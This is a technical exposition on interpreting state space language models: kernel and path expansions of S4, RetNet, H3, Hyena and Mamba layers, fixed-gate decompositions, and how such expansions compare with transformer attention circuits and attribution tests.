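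Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_d S^d ⊗ (W_U M_d W_E)

where S^d shifts the text by d positions. Every term is a token-to-token table like an OV circuit, but there is one table per distance. In "keep in mind", the word "keep" stands one position before "in", and in "keep it in mind" it stands two before. The tables for distances 1 and 2 must both record that "keep" favours "mind".

### Stacking the layers

Suppose two such layers follow one another with no nonlinearity between them. Their product expands as in an attention-only transformer:

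(Id + L₂)(Id + L₁) = Id + L₁ + L₂ + L₂L₁

The last term is the composition of the two layers. For a single channel, information that travels d tokens in total can travel j of them in the first layer and d − j in the second, so the kernel of the composition is

K_d = Σ_{j=0}^{d} K²_{d−j} K¹_j

where the superscripts number the layers. In other words, the kernels convolve. With many channels the same formula holds with the matrices M_d in place of the numbers, and their order then matters.

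Take a first layer with kernel 0.9^d and a second with kernel 0.5^d. Their composition has these weights:

- distance 0: 1
- distance 1: 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4
- distance 2: 0.81 + 0.45 + 0.25 = 1.51

At distance 3 the weight falls to about 1.48. Each layer alone gives the most weight to the current token, but the path through both layers gives the most weight to the token two positions back.

Longer stacks are easier to handle with transfer functions. The transfer function of a kernel is the power series

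K̂(z) = K_0 + K_1 z + K_2 z² + … = C (I − zA)⁻¹ B

in which the power of z records how many tokens back a weight applies. (Engineers usually write 1/z for the same purpose.) Multiplying two power series convolves their coefficients, so the transfer function of a path is the product of the transfer functions along it. In the example,

1/(1 − 0.9z) · 1/(1 − 0.5z) = 2.25/(1 − 0.9z) − 1.25/(1 − 0.5z)

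and the weight at distance d is therefore 2.25 · 0.9^d − 1.25 · 0.5^d. The composition has the same two decays as the layers it came from, with new coefficients. Only when both layers share a decay a does a new shape appear, (d + 1) a^d.

A stack of L layers, each with its residual connection, has the transfer function (1 + K̂_L) ⋯ (1 + K̂_1). Expanding this product for 24 layers gives about 17 million paths, but they don't have to be listed, because the whole product is the transfer function of one larger time-invariant layer whose state is as big as the layers' states combined. No layer can change another layer's pattern, so there is no Q- or K-composition. Every path contributes by V-composition, and the expansion of the logits is complete.

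This simplicity also limits what the stack can compute. However many layers it has, its logits are a sum of one term per token, with each term looked up in a fixed table for that token's distance from the current position.

### Modes and the ranking of terms

The numbers inside the state have no fixed meaning. Gu and colleagues prove in the S4 paper that replacing A, B and C by V⁻¹AV, V⁻¹B and CV, for any invertible matrix V, leaves the layer's output unchanged. An analysis therefore needs quantities that survive such a change of basis. The kernel is one. Another is the set of modes, which are the separate decaying signals that make up the kernel. If A is diagonal with entries a_n, then

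K_d = Σ_n C_n B_n a_n^d

and each mode needs only a decay a_n and a weight C_n B_n. A complex a_n describes an oscillation that fades, and such modes come in pairs so that the kernel stays real. In *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*, Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022) note that almost every layer of this kind has an equivalent diagonal form. S4's initial matrix has one only on paper, since the change of basis involves numbers as large as 2^(4N/3) for a state of size N. S4D makes A diagonal from the start and performs about as well.

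An attention-only transformer offers no obvious way to say which of its many terms matter. For time-invariant layers, control engineers worked out several. The simplest scores each mode by its energy, the sum of its squared weights over all distances:

E_n = |C_n|² |B_n|² / (1 − |a_n|²)

In *AIRE-Prune*, Padhy, Camacho and Mukhopadhyay (2026) removed the lowest-energy modes from S5, a relative of S4 in which all channels share one state. On the Long Range Arena, a set of classification tasks with long inputs, they deleted an average of 60.8% of the modes without retraining and lost 0.29% accuracy. An earlier method, LAST, ranks modes by the most they can amplify any input, which can differ from the ranking by energy. For example, a mode with weight 2 and decay 0.5 has slightly more energy than one with weight 1 and decay 0.9 (5.33 against 5.26), but it can amplify an input by a factor of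 at most 4, compared with 10 for the second mode.

Both methods score each mode separately, so they miss cancellation between modes. In the two-layer example, the energies of the modes 2.25 · 0.9^d and −1.25 · 0.5^d add up to 28.7, but the kernel's energy is only 18.5. Hankel singular values account for this cancellation. They are the singular values of the matrix with entries K_{i+j}, which describes how past inputs affect future outputs through the state. The number of non-zero values is the smallest state size that can reproduce the kernel exactly.

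Balanced truncation keeps only the directions with the largest values. Its error is at most twice the sum of the discarded values, a bound that *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) uses to shrink layers. In the example, the two values are about 11.1 and 0.94, so a layer whose state is a single number could approximate the composition with an error of at most 1.9 times the size of the input. For comparison, the composition itself can amplify an input by a factor of 20.

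Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, found that the Hankel singular values of layers trained on an image task fall off slowly, so a much smaller layer cannot closely approximate the same function. Penalising the sum of these values during training made the layers up to 10 times more compressible while keeping accuracy high. Forgione, Mejari and Piga (2024), in *Model order reduction of deep structured state-space models*, had used a similar penalty to model ground vibration data from an aircraft.

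The slow fall-off seems to conflict with Padhy and colleagues' deletion of 60.8% of the modes. Part of the explanation may be that they required only that classification accuracy stay the same, and their pruned models still kept two fifths of the modes. An interpreter who wants a short list of terms would probably have to train the model to have one. The energy score also assumes that the input is equally strong at all frequencies, which may not be true of the signals inside a language model.

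### What a fixed kernel cannot do

A purely time-invariant layer has no QK circuit. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) draws a rough parallel between S4's B and C and the keys and queries of attention, since they control what enters and leaves the state. But B and C don't depend on the input. In a one-layer transformer, "in" can attend to "keep" while other tokens don't. In a one-layer time-invariant model, a "keep" two tokens back raises the logit of "mind" by the same amount whatever the present token is, and the present token can only add its own contribution.

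Gu and Dao's Selective Copying test isolates this weakness, and the plain S4 layer scored only 18.3% on it. In the ordinary copying task, the gap between a token and the place where the model must repeat it is constant, so a kernel with a spike at that distance solves the task. In the selective version, the model must memorise 16 tokens in a sequence of 4,096, and the gaps are random, so no fixed kernel works for every sequence.

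### Multiplications that keep the expansion exact

A layer can compare tokens and still have an exact expansion if it multiplies a fixed number of linear functions of its input. Its output is a polynomial whose coefficients depend only on the weights and whose degree doesn't grow with the length of the text.

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Retentive Network*, built such a layer for a model called RetNet. Leaving out position information for the moment, each head runs

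H_t = γ H_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ, y_t = H_tᵀ q_t

with queries, keys and values that are linear in the stream and a constant decay γ. Unrolling the recurrence and substituting the three matrices gives

y_t = Σ_{s≤t} γ^{t−s} (x_tᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_s) W_V x_s

Each term contains x_t once and x_s twice, and γ^{t−s} is a constant for a given distance, so the degree is 3 at every distance. A decay computed from the input would add a factor for every token between s and t. The QK and OV matrices are those of an attention head, but there is no softmax, so each score multiplied by the decay is the mixing weight and doesn't depend on the rest of the text. RetNet also rotates its queries and keys by angles that depend only on position, which replaces the single QK matrix with a fixed matrix for each distance. Sun and colleagues point out that the layer would reduce to S4 if queries and keys ignored the content.

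RetNet does not learn its decays. In the language models that Sun and colleagues trained, they ranged from about 0.969 to 0.998 across heads, so a token's contribution halves after about 22 tokens in the fastest-decaying head and 355 in the slowest. *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II*, a blog post by Mamba-2's developers, classes RetNet and linear attention, which has no decay, as special cases of the Mamba-2 layer.

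Each of the three factors in a second-layer term reads from a stream that already contains first-layer outputs of degree 3, so the degree rises to 9 with two layers and 3^L with L layers. If the first layer has 8 heads, each factor can come from the embedding or any of those heads, so each second-layer head has 9³ = 729 terms. That is many terms, but a single expansion of the logits includes all three kinds of composition (Q, K and V). In a transformer, the softmax keeps Q- and K-composition out of that sum.

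Of the models in the previous section's table, RWKV-5 has a recurrence of this kind. Its decays are constants, so its mixing weight is r_tᵀ diag(w)^{t−s} k_s, apart from a learned bonus for the current token. The token shift makes every factor a sum over two neighbouring tokens, so one cubic term becomes eight. RWKV-4 does not have such a recurrence, because it exponentiates its keys and divides by a running sum.

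H3, which Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, designed, reaches degree 3 by another route. It places its multiplications between two fixed convolutions. For heads of dimension one,

y_t = q_t Σ_{s≤t} ψ_{t−s} v_s Σ_{r≤s} φ_{s−r} k_r

where φ is a short kernel that looks back a few tokens and ψ is a long one. A term can therefore involve three different tokens. Fu and colleagues explain how this solves associative recall, where the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" followed by "a" and must answer "2". The short kernel carries the key "a" forward by one token, where it meets the value "2". Their product enters the long memory, and the query at the final "a" reads it out. An attention-only transformer needs two layers for an induction head of this kind. In a one-layer H3 model without normalisation or MLPs, the term is also easy to read, because each of q, k and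 v assigns one number per channel to every vocabulary entry.

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, generalised the pattern to any number of steps. A Hyena layer of order N computes N + 1 linear functions of its input, v and x¹ to x^N. It sets z¹ = v and repeats

z^{n+1}_t = x^n_t (h^n ∗ z^n)_t

where ∗ is convolution and h^n a fixed kernel. The convolution leaves the degree as it was and the multiplication raises it by one, so after N steps the output has degree N + 1. H3 is the case N = 2. A small network generates Hyena's kernels from the distance alone, which does no harm to the expansion, since one can evaluate that network once and keep the numbers. The cost is in the number of terms. An output of order 2 sums over every pair of earlier positions, and at token 2,048 there are about 2.1 million pairs.

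| Layer | Mixing weight of token s at token t | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| S4, S4D, Linear Recurrent Unit | K_{t−s} | 1 |
| RetNet | γ^{t−s} q_tᵀ k_s, with fixed rotations | 3 |
| RWKV-5 | r_tᵀ diag(w)^{t−s} k_s | 3 |
| H3, head dimension one | q_t ψ_{t−s} (φ ∗ k)_s | 3 |
| Hyena of order N | A sum over chains of tokens from s to t | N + 1 |

### How much the multiplications recover

The added products work well on short tests. Fu and colleagues trained two-layer models to recall the token after a special marker in sequences of 30 tokens. S4D reached 35.6% accuracy and H3 reached 100%. On associative recall, S4D scored 86.0% and H3 scored 99.8%. The gap was smaller on ordinary text, where models of about 125 million parameters had a perplexity of 24.9 with S4D, 21.0 with H3 and 20.6 with attention.

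Selective Copying remained hard for H3, which scored 57.0% in Gu and Dao's comparison, and for Hyena, which scored 30.1%. Both can select which tokens to write based on content, but a written token's weight then changes with distance on a fixed schedule, regardless of how much of the text in between is filler.

Gu and Dao's induction test is less direct evidence. They trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens and then tested them on longer ones. H3 and Hyena were perfect at 256 tokens but dropped to 39.5% and 44.1% at 1,024, while Mamba stayed perfect up to a million. A softmax attention model with rotary embeddings also dropped, to 31.3% at 1,024, so the test measures how well a solution carries over to longer sequences.

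Another experiment by Gu and Dao gives more direct evidence of how much performance a model loses by keeping its recurrence exactly expandable. They varied which of Mamba's parameters depend on the input, in language models of about 350 million parameters. Perplexity was 10.93 with all of them constant and 8.71 with all of them input-dependent. Making only the write vector B input-dependent gave 10.15, and making only the read vector C input-dependent gave 9.98. Either change alone would keep the recurrence polynomial, because the decay stays constant, but each closed less than half of the gap. They did not report making both B and C input-dependent with a constant step size, which would be the closest match to RetNet. Sun and colleagues found that RetNet overtook their transformer baseline above 2 billion parameters.

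### The nonlinearities between the layers

None of these trained models is a polynomial from end to end. S4 stacks have nonlinear activation functions between layers, without which they would collapse into a single convolution. H3 and Hyena layers alternate with MLPs. RetNet also has MLPs, and it normalises each head's output and applies a SiLU gate.

On some long-sequence tasks, a network can use exactly expandable recurrences without losing accuracy, provided that it has nonlinear blocks between its layers. In *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) started from a six-layer network with a tanh inside each recurrence and MLP-like blocks between the layers. When they removed the tanh, accuracy on a task with nested list operations rose from 43.9% to 50.4%. They then added diagonal complex matrices, a more stable parametrisation and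 a normalisation to produce the Linear Recurrent Unit, which matched S4 and its relatives on the Long Range Arena.

Orvieto and colleagues explain this in terms of frequencies. A time-invariant layer can strengthen, weaken or delay each frequency in a signal, but it cannot create new ones, whereas a nonlinear function can. Squaring a wave, for instance, produces a wave of twice the frequency. Multiplying two signals also creates new frequencies, as Poli and colleagues note of Hyena's products, and it leaves the expansion exact. An MLP with an ordinary activation function creates them too, but the expansion is then no longer exact.

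In a trained S4 model, as in a transformer with MLPs, the expansion is therefore exact only between one nonlinear block and the next, apart from normalisation. For each distance between positions, it gives one matrix linking the outputs of the earlier block's neurons to the inputs of the later block's neurons.

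## What does an expansion of Mamba look like once its gates are fixed?

Mamba's step sizes and its write and read vectors change with the input, so no single kernel describes it. But one can record the value of every gate on one text and hold it fixed, as Elhage and colleagues did with a transformer's attention patterns. The result is a fixed-gate expansion, a sum over paths that reproduces the model's output exactly on that text.

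### Unrolling the recurrence

For a single channel, with A written as a diagonal matrix, Mamba runs

h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t u_t

y_t = C_tᵀ h_t

Substituting each step into the next gives a weighted sum of inputs, as it did for S4, but the power of one decay becomes a product of different decays:

y_t = Σ_{s≤t} α_{t,s} u_s, with α_{t,s} = C_tᵀ [exp(Δ_t A) ⋯ exp(Δ_{s+1} A)] B_s Δ_s

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, pointed out that this has the form of an attention layer, with α as the attention pattern. Dao and Gu derived the same matrix for selective recurrences in general. Mamba never computes this pattern when it runs, but anyone who has recorded the gates can compute it.

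Because A is diagonal, the exponentials merge:

α_{t,s} = Σ_n C_t[n] B_s[n] Δ_s exp(A_n (Δ_{s+1} + … + Δ_t))

The sum of step sizes in the exponent takes the place of distance in a time-invariant layer. Even a long stretch of filler tokens adds almost nothing to this sum if their step sizes are tiny.

Take a channel with a single state entry, A = −1, and step sizes of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.7 at three successive tokens. Between token 1 and token 3 the state shrinks by e^(−0.1) and then by e^(−0.7). Token 1 therefore reaches token 3 with the factor e^(−0.8) = 0.449, times C_3 B_1 and times its own step size, which is 1.0. If every B and C equals 1, the full set of mixing weights is:

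| | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At token 1 | 1.000 | | |
| At token 2 | 0.905 | 0.100 | |
| At token 3 | 0.449 | 0.050 | 0.700 |

Token 2 is closer to token 3 than token 1 is, but it has only a ninth of the weight because the layer wrote it weakly.

Unlike attention weights, these don't sum to one (the last row adds up to 1.199), and they can be negative if C_t and B_s point in opposite directions. A token with a large step size also reduces only the weights of the tokens before it, whereas a token with a high score in a softmax head reduces the weights of all the others in the same proportion. For example, if we replace token 2 with one whose step size is 2.0, token 1's weight at token 3 falls from 0.449 to e^(−2.7) = 0.067, while token 3's weight on itself stays at 0.7.

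The step size Δ_s can belong to the value, which is what the layer moves, or to the key, which helps determine how strongly the layer moves it. Ren, Li and Liu (2024), in *Exploring the Limitations of Mamba in COPY and CoT Reasoning*, treat Δ_s u_s as the value, B_s as the key and C_t as the query. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) puts Δ_s with the key instead. The output is the same either way. Putting Δ_s with the value is a little tidier for Mamba, because all channels share B and C while each has its own step size.

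### Carrying the expansion through the block

The weights α cover only the recurrence. In *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024), the expansion takes in the rest of the Mamba block as well. Working backwards from the output, channel d contributes four more factors:

1. The output gate multiplies y_t by z_t. Once recorded, z_t is a constant.
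2. Because SiLU(v) = σ(v) · v, holding σ(v) at its recorded value, written σ_s below, leaves a linear function of v.
3. The short convolution, with weights f_0, f_1 and so on, is already linear.
4. Normalisation divides the stream at token r by a recorded number ρ_r. Its learned scales merge into the matrix W_in that feeds the recurrence.

Multiplying these together gives the weight with which token r in the residual stream reaches token t through channel d:

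β_{t,r} = z_t · (Σ_j α_{t,r+j} σ_{r+j} f_j) / ρ_r

Every factor here except ρ_r belongs to channel d. The sum over j appears because the convolution spreads token r over the next few positions before the recurrence reads it. The block as a whole adds

Σ_d Σ_{r≤t} β^{(d)}_{t,r} W_out[:,d] W_in[d,:] x_r

to the stream, where W_out[:,d] is a column of the output matrix and W_in[d,:] a row of the input matrix.

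Mamba also adds a constant multiple of u_t to y_t, which adds a constant to α_{t,t}. The convolution has a bias, which yields terms that don't come from any token. The complete formula includes both, as does the version of the decomposition in *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025).

Wolf and colleagues leave out W_in and W_out because neither moves information between tokens. That is reasonable for a heat map of which tokens matter, but a path expansion needs both matrices, because they determine what information a channel moves.

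Fixing the sigmoid in SiLU involves a choice, not obvious from the algebra, about how to divide the output among tokens. Say the convolution adds 2 from one token and −1 from the next, so SiLU receives 1 and returns 0.731. Holding the sigmoid at σ(1) = 0.731 credits the tokens with 1.462 and −0.731, which sum to the correct output. But the factor 0.731 itself depends on both tokens, and nothing in the model requires applying it equally to both contributions.

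Pitorro and Treviso instead apply SiLU to each token's part separately, which gives 1.762 and −0.269. These add up to 1.493, about twice the true value. They found this method still approximated trained layers better than the Taylor expansions they tried. They also retrained Mamba without this SiLU, which removed the error and left task performance about the same.

Relevance propagation, another way of assigning credit to tokens, has trouble with the same parts of the block. It passes a prediction's score backwards through the network, layer by layer, and is designed to keep the total constant. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) lists Mamba's SiLU, selective recurrence and output gate as the components that cause trouble. Holding all three fixed makes the block linear, so the total stays constant apart from biases.

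### Each channel as an attention head

In the formula above, each channel looks like an attention head with its own pattern β^{(d)} and OV matrix W_out[:,d] W_in[d,:]. Considering only the recurrence, Dao and Gu likewise describe Mamba as having heads of dimension one.

The OV matrix of a channel has rank one, because the channel reads a single number from each token and writes a multiple of a single direction into the residual stream. In a one-layer model, the channel's whole OV circuit can therefore be written as two lists of vocabulary length. W_in[d,:] W_E gives the number that the channel reads from each token, and W_U W_out[:,d] gives its effect on each logit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the two lists contain 100,000 numbers, while the full token-by-token matrix has 2.5 billion.

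The patterns make these simple matrices harder to interpret. A rank-one matrix has at most one nonzero eigenvalue, and in an attention head a positive eigenvalue suggests copying. Attention weights are never negative, so the OV matrix alone determines whether a head raises or lowers a logit. In Mamba, β can have either sign, because the convolution weights, the output gate, and the product of B and C can each be negative. The same channel could therefore copy a token in one text and suppress it in another.

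Mamba also has many channels. Mamba-130M, the smallest released Mamba language model, has 24 layers of 1,536 channels, or 36,864 heads, counting each channel as a head. GPT-2 small, a transformer of about the same size, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144.

The comparison partly exaggerates the difference, because each GPT-2 head has 64 dimensions and can be split into 64 rank-one pieces. GPT-2 small has 9,216 such pieces, a quarter as many as Mamba, but they share 144 patterns, while each of Mamba's pieces has its own. Ali and colleagues count a separate pattern for each of a channel's N state entries, because each entry contributes its own term to α. With N = 16, this gives about 590,000 patterns in Mamba-130M.

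For a text of 1,000 tokens, the 36,864 patterns contain about 18 billion weights. Pitorro and Treviso say that inspecting all the patterns by hand quickly becomes infeasible.

The patterns within a layer still have a lot in common. Ali and colleagues note that two channels' recurrences differ only in A and in the step sizes. The output gates, SiLU factors and convolution weights also differ between channels. To trace features through a small model, the blog post *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* treats channels as heads and replaces the convolution with the ratio of each activation after it to the activation before it. This is simpler than the exact sum over j, but it attributes to the current token whatever the convolution brought in from neighbouring tokens.

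### What Mamba-2 restores

Mamba-2 gives all channels in a head one step size and one decay a_t. Because a_t is a single number, it factors out of the product:

α_{t,s} = (a_t ⋯ a_{s+1}) · Δ_s C_tᵀ B_s

All the channels of a head now share this weight. Dao and Gu call the result state space duality, because the same layer has two forms. One is the recurrence, whose cost grows in proportion to the length of the text. The other is a matrix product that resembles attention:

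Y = (L ∘ QKᵀ) V, with L_{t,s} = a_t ⋯ a_{s+1}

Here the rows of Q, K and V hold the read vectors, write vectors and inputs, respectively, with the step sizes absorbed into K or V, and ∘ is elementwise multiplication. L is zero wherever s is later than t. It replaces a transformer's position embeddings, and Dao and Gu describe it as a data-dependent positional mask.

A single decay per head is sufficient for a shared pattern, but it isn't necessary. RWKV-6 has a separate decay for each key channel, and its mixing weight is

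α_{t,s} = r_tᵀ diag(w_t ⊙ ⋯ ⊙ w_{s+1}) k_s

This is still one number for all the value channels of a head. The same holds for RWKV-7, where a product of full matrices stands between r_t and k_s. These models lose only the factorisation into a mask and a dot product. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) explains that this factorisation relies on all state coordinates sharing one decay. The mLSTM of xLSTM has a shared pattern like Mamba-2's, with its normaliser recorded as one more number. The scheme does not cover sLSTM, because its gates depend on its own earlier outputs.

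If Mamba-2 consisted only of this recurrence between two matrices, each head would have the form A ⊗ W_OV, and one could analyse it like a transformer head. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish et al., 2026) studies a Mamba layer without gates, step sizes or nonlinearities, which reduces to a convolution followed by linear attention. The convolution alone would complicate the analysis only a little, because its weights are constants and each head would have one fixed matrix for each shift.

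The output gate is a bigger problem. It has a separate value for every channel, and so do the SiLU factors on the way in. A Mamba-2 head therefore moves information from token r to token t through the matrix

W_out diag(z_t) [Σ_j α_{t,r+j} diag(σ_{r+j} ⊙ f_j)] W_in

apart from normalisation, where W_out and W_in now stand for the parts that belong to this head. The diagonal matrices sit between the two weight matrices and change with both tokens, so the head has no single OV matrix. The GroupNorm step after the gate is harmless by comparison, because it divides a whole group of channels by one number.

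The gate also makes a head's OV effect depend on the present token, so the head can avoid the errors that an attention head makes when it handles both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose a Mamba-2 head has two channels that respond to "keep", one writing towards "mind" and the other towards "bay". If the gate opens only the first channel when the present token is "in" and only the second when it is "at", the head predicts both phrases without also making "keep … in bay" or "keep … at mind" more likely.

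Mamba-3 has neither the convolution nor the SiLU after it. In its basic version, where each head writes one product per token, a head therefore contributes

W_out diag(z_t) Σ_s α_{t,s} W_in x_s

apart from normalisation. What the head reads from a token is then the same at every position, and only the writing side varies, with one set of gate values for each present token.

### Two layers

Two Mamba layers with fixed gates expand like two attention layers. The direct path and one term per channel come first. After them comes a term for every pair of channels, with d in the first layer and e in the second:

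(β^{(e)} β^{(d)}) ⊗ W_out²[:,e] (W_in²[e,:] W_out¹[:,d]) W_in¹[d,:]

The superscripts on the weight matrices are layer numbers. The expression in brackets is a row times a column, so it is a single number. It measures how strongly channel e reads the direction that channel d writes, and it doesn't depend on the text. Together these numbers form the matrix W_in² W_out¹, which anyone with the weights can compute in one multiplication.

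The patterns multiply as matrices, so information can change layers at any token on the way. Suppose both layers have the weights from the three-token example. Information from token 1 can reach token 3 by changing layers at token 1 (0.449 · 1.000), at token 2 (0.050 · 0.905) or at token 3 (0.700 · 0.449). These three products add up to 0.809, compared with 0.449 through one layer.

Two Mamba layers with 1,536 channels each have 3,072 single-channel terms and 2,359,296 pairs of channels, while two attention layers with 12 heads each have 24 single-head terms and 144 pairs. All 24 layers of Mamba-130M together have 1,537²⁴ paths, or about 3 × 10⁷⁶. An attention-only model with GPT-2 small's 12 layers of 12 heads would have about 2 × 10¹³. Mamba-2's heads don't reduce the count, because they must be split into channels again before every term has a fixed matrix.

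Both architectures have too many paths to list individually, but one can still measure them in groups. Elhage and colleagues measured how much paths of each length lower the loss. Their procedure requires only that the model be linear once certain values are fixed, so it would also work for Mamba, with recorded gates in place of recorded attention patterns.

It would also have the same limitation, which is greater in Mamba. The pair terms include only what the first layer adds to the inputs that the second layer moves. The first layer can also change the second layer's step sizes, write and read vectors, SiLU factors and output gate, but the expansion uses recorded values for these, so it doesn't show the first layer's effect on them separately.

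### Exactness is cheap

The expansion reproduces Mamba's output, but that is no evidence that it describes Mamba well. *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) writes an entire transformer, including its MLPs and normalisation, as one linear operator that depends on the input. It rewrites each activation φ(v) as the ratio φ(v)/v times v, then holds the ratio fixed. The Mamba expansion treats SiLU the same way.

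Golden (2025) did something similar with Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and other released models in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. Golden held the softmax weights, activation factors and normalisation at their values for one prompt. A set of matrices, one per input token, then reproduced the output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. Golden notes that these matrices fail for other inputs, even ones close to that prompt.

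How much an expansion explains depends partly on how much it holds fixed. In Mamba-130M, the expansion fixes 4,641 recorded numbers per token in each layer: 1,536 step sizes, 1,536 SiLU factors, 1,536 output gates, 16 entries each for B and C, and one normalisation factor. By comparison, the residual stream that the layer reads has only 768 coordinates per token.

The SiLU factors and output gates alone number 3,072 per layer, the same as the number of neurons in one MLP layer of GPT-2 small. Elhage and colleagues stopped their expansion at the MLPs, while a fixed-gate expansion of Mamba continues through just as many nonlinear functions in each layer. A fair comparison would allow nonlinearities to be held fixed in both architectures or in neither.

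### Changed inputs

A more demanding test is whether an expansion made on one input predicts what happens on another. The function x² shows why this is hard. At x = 3, one can write it as 3 · x and hold the first factor fixed. This gives the correct value at x = 3, but at x = 4 it gives 12 instead of 16, while the tangent line at x = 3 gives 15. Holding the factor fixed gives the wrong slope because it ignores how the factor changes with x. Mamba multiplies several input-dependent factors even within a single token, and the fixed-gate expansion lets only one of them vary.

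The three-token example can fail in the same way. Suppose the inputs u_1, u_2 and u_3 to the channel are all 1, so y_3 is 1.199. If we replace token 2 with a token that gives this channel the same input but has a step size of 2.0, which is possible because the step size also depends on the other channels, the fixed-gate expansion predicts no change in y_3. But token 1's contribution falls to 0.067, token 2's rises from 0.050 to 0.993, and y_3 becomes 1.760.

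Atad and colleagues give a bound on the error for changed inputs. If T_X is the operator recorded on input X, F the transformer and ε the change, then

‖T_X(X + ε) − F(X + ε)‖ ≤ ‖T_X‖ ‖ε‖ + ‖F(X + ε) − F(X)‖

This bound follows from the triangle inequality, since T_X is exact at X, but it is weak. Its last term is the size of the change in the model's own output, which is exactly the error of predicting that the output stays the same. The bound therefore gives no reason to think that the recorded operator predicts better than a constant. It also shrinks only in proportion to a small change, whereas the error of a tangent approximation to a smooth function shrinks with the square of the change.

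### What the tests found

Most experiments use the expansion for an easier task, ranking the input tokens by importance. The experimenter masks the highest-ranked tokens and measures how much the output changes; a better ranking produces a larger change.

By this measure, *TensorLens* did well on models that read the whole input at once. Atad and colleagues scored each method by the area under the curve of changes in the final hidden state. On DeiT-Base, an image classifier, the best *TensorLens* variant scored above 0.82, while methods that only combine attention maps stayed below 0.6. On BERT, a text model, it scored 0.158, while those methods stayed below 0.09.

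The full operator had no such advantage on models that predict the next token, which are the relevant ones here. It ranked tokens no better than a much cruder summary, a plain average over heads and layers of attention maps adjusted for value vectors, the residual connection and normalisation. Both scored 3.708 on Pythia-1B, and the average did better on Phi-1.5, at 0.934 against 0.892. Atad and colleagues suggest that next-token predictors rely mostly on nearby tokens, which would make the test less informative.

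For Mamba, including the whole block seems to help. Wolf and colleagues compared patterns computed from the whole block with those from the recurrence alone, on language models of 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters, and found improvements of about 2% on one masking measure and 10% or more on another. They also removed components from the formula for an image version of Mamba and measured how well the resulting maps outlined the main object in a picture. The overlap with the true outline was 62.5% for the full formula, 62.4% without the SiLU factor, 55.8% without the output gate and 50.6% without the convolution. The recurrence alone scored 53.2%, higher than the version that lacked only the convolution, so the components' effects are not additive.

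Copying is a cleaner test because the right source for each copied token is known. Pitorro and Treviso trained Mamba and Mamba-2 to copy sequences and measured how well each method identified the right source, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Mamba-2, patterns from the recurrence alone scored 0.79, and their decomposition of the whole block scored 0.98. For the original Mamba, the gain was smaller, from 0.84 to 0.88. Their decomposition is not exact on either model because it splits SiLU approximately, but a decomposition can evidently find the right tokens without being exact.

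Atad and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to prediction on new inputs. They recorded the operator on three examples of a relation, such as the one between an occupation and its typical workplace, then averaged the three operators and applied the result to new subjects. On Pythia-1B, for most relations, the averaged operator reproduced the model's top answer more often than an earlier method based on ordinary derivatives did. For some relations, such as the typical age of people in an occupation, both methods were close to guessing.

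So a recorded operator can carry over to other inputs, at least when little else changes. The prompts in this experiment had the same length and format and differed mainly in the example words. The researchers also kept only the test cases where the right answer was among the model's top 20 predictions. They applied the older method to input embeddings, although its designers built it for intermediate layers.

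In Mamba, we can predict which changes to the recurrence's input u_t will leave the mixing weights α_{t,s} unchanged. Dao and Gu describe the step sizes, B and C as a low-rank projection of this input. In Mamba-130M, the projection depends on only 80 directions of the 1,536-dimensional u_t. A change confined to the remaining 1,456 dimensions leaves every α_{t,s} unchanged, so the unrolled recurrence predicts the new y_t without error. This guarantee covers only the recurrence, because a change that starts in the residual stream also passes through the SiLU before it reaches u_t and can alter the output gate.

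## Is there a counterpart of the QK circuit?

Of the 80 directions of u_t that determine the mixing weights in a Mamba-130M layer, 16 feed the write vector B_t, 16 feed the read vector C_t, and the other 48 feed the step sizes. The read and write vectors correspond to the queries and keys of attention, but attention has nothing like the step sizes. A QK circuit gives the score between two tokens regardless of the rest of the text. One can derive a similar score for the part of Mamba's mixing weight that comes from the read and write vectors, but the part that comes from the step sizes needs a different description.

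### Match, write strength and decay

A Mamba-2 head uses one decay for its whole state, so its mixing weight is a product of three numbers:

α_{t,s} = (C_tᵀ B_s) · Δ_s · exp(A (Δ_{s+1} + … + Δ_t))

C_tᵀ B_s measures how well tokens s and t match, and it resembles an attention score. Δ_s is the write strength of token s. The exponential is the decay between the two tokens, which depends on every token from s+1 through t.

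An attention head exponentiates its scores, while Mamba uses the match without exponentiating it, so a good match compensates less easily for distance. Ren and colleagues prove that a Mamba layer of fixed size can copy an earlier token if the match exceeds a bound that grows exponentially with how far back the relevant tokens reach. For attention, a score that grows with the logarithm of the text's length is enough. With a decay of 0.9 per token, for example, a token 50 positions back keeps about 0.5% of its weight, and its match would have to be 194 times larger to compensate. A head can avoid this by keeping its decays close to 1, but that requires small step sizes at all the tokens in between.

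### The match

In the original Mamba, B_t and C_t are linear in u_t, so the match is bilinear in the recurrence's inputs:

C_tᵀ B_s = u_tᵀ (W_Cᵀ W_B) u_s

The matrix W_Cᵀ W_B takes the place of W_QK. Turning it into a table over the vocabulary also requires a map from tokens to u_t, which is hard to get because the convolution and SiLU come between them. The same is true of Mamba-2. Mamba-3 has neither step, so its match is bilinear in the residual stream apart from normalisation, added constants and the rotations.

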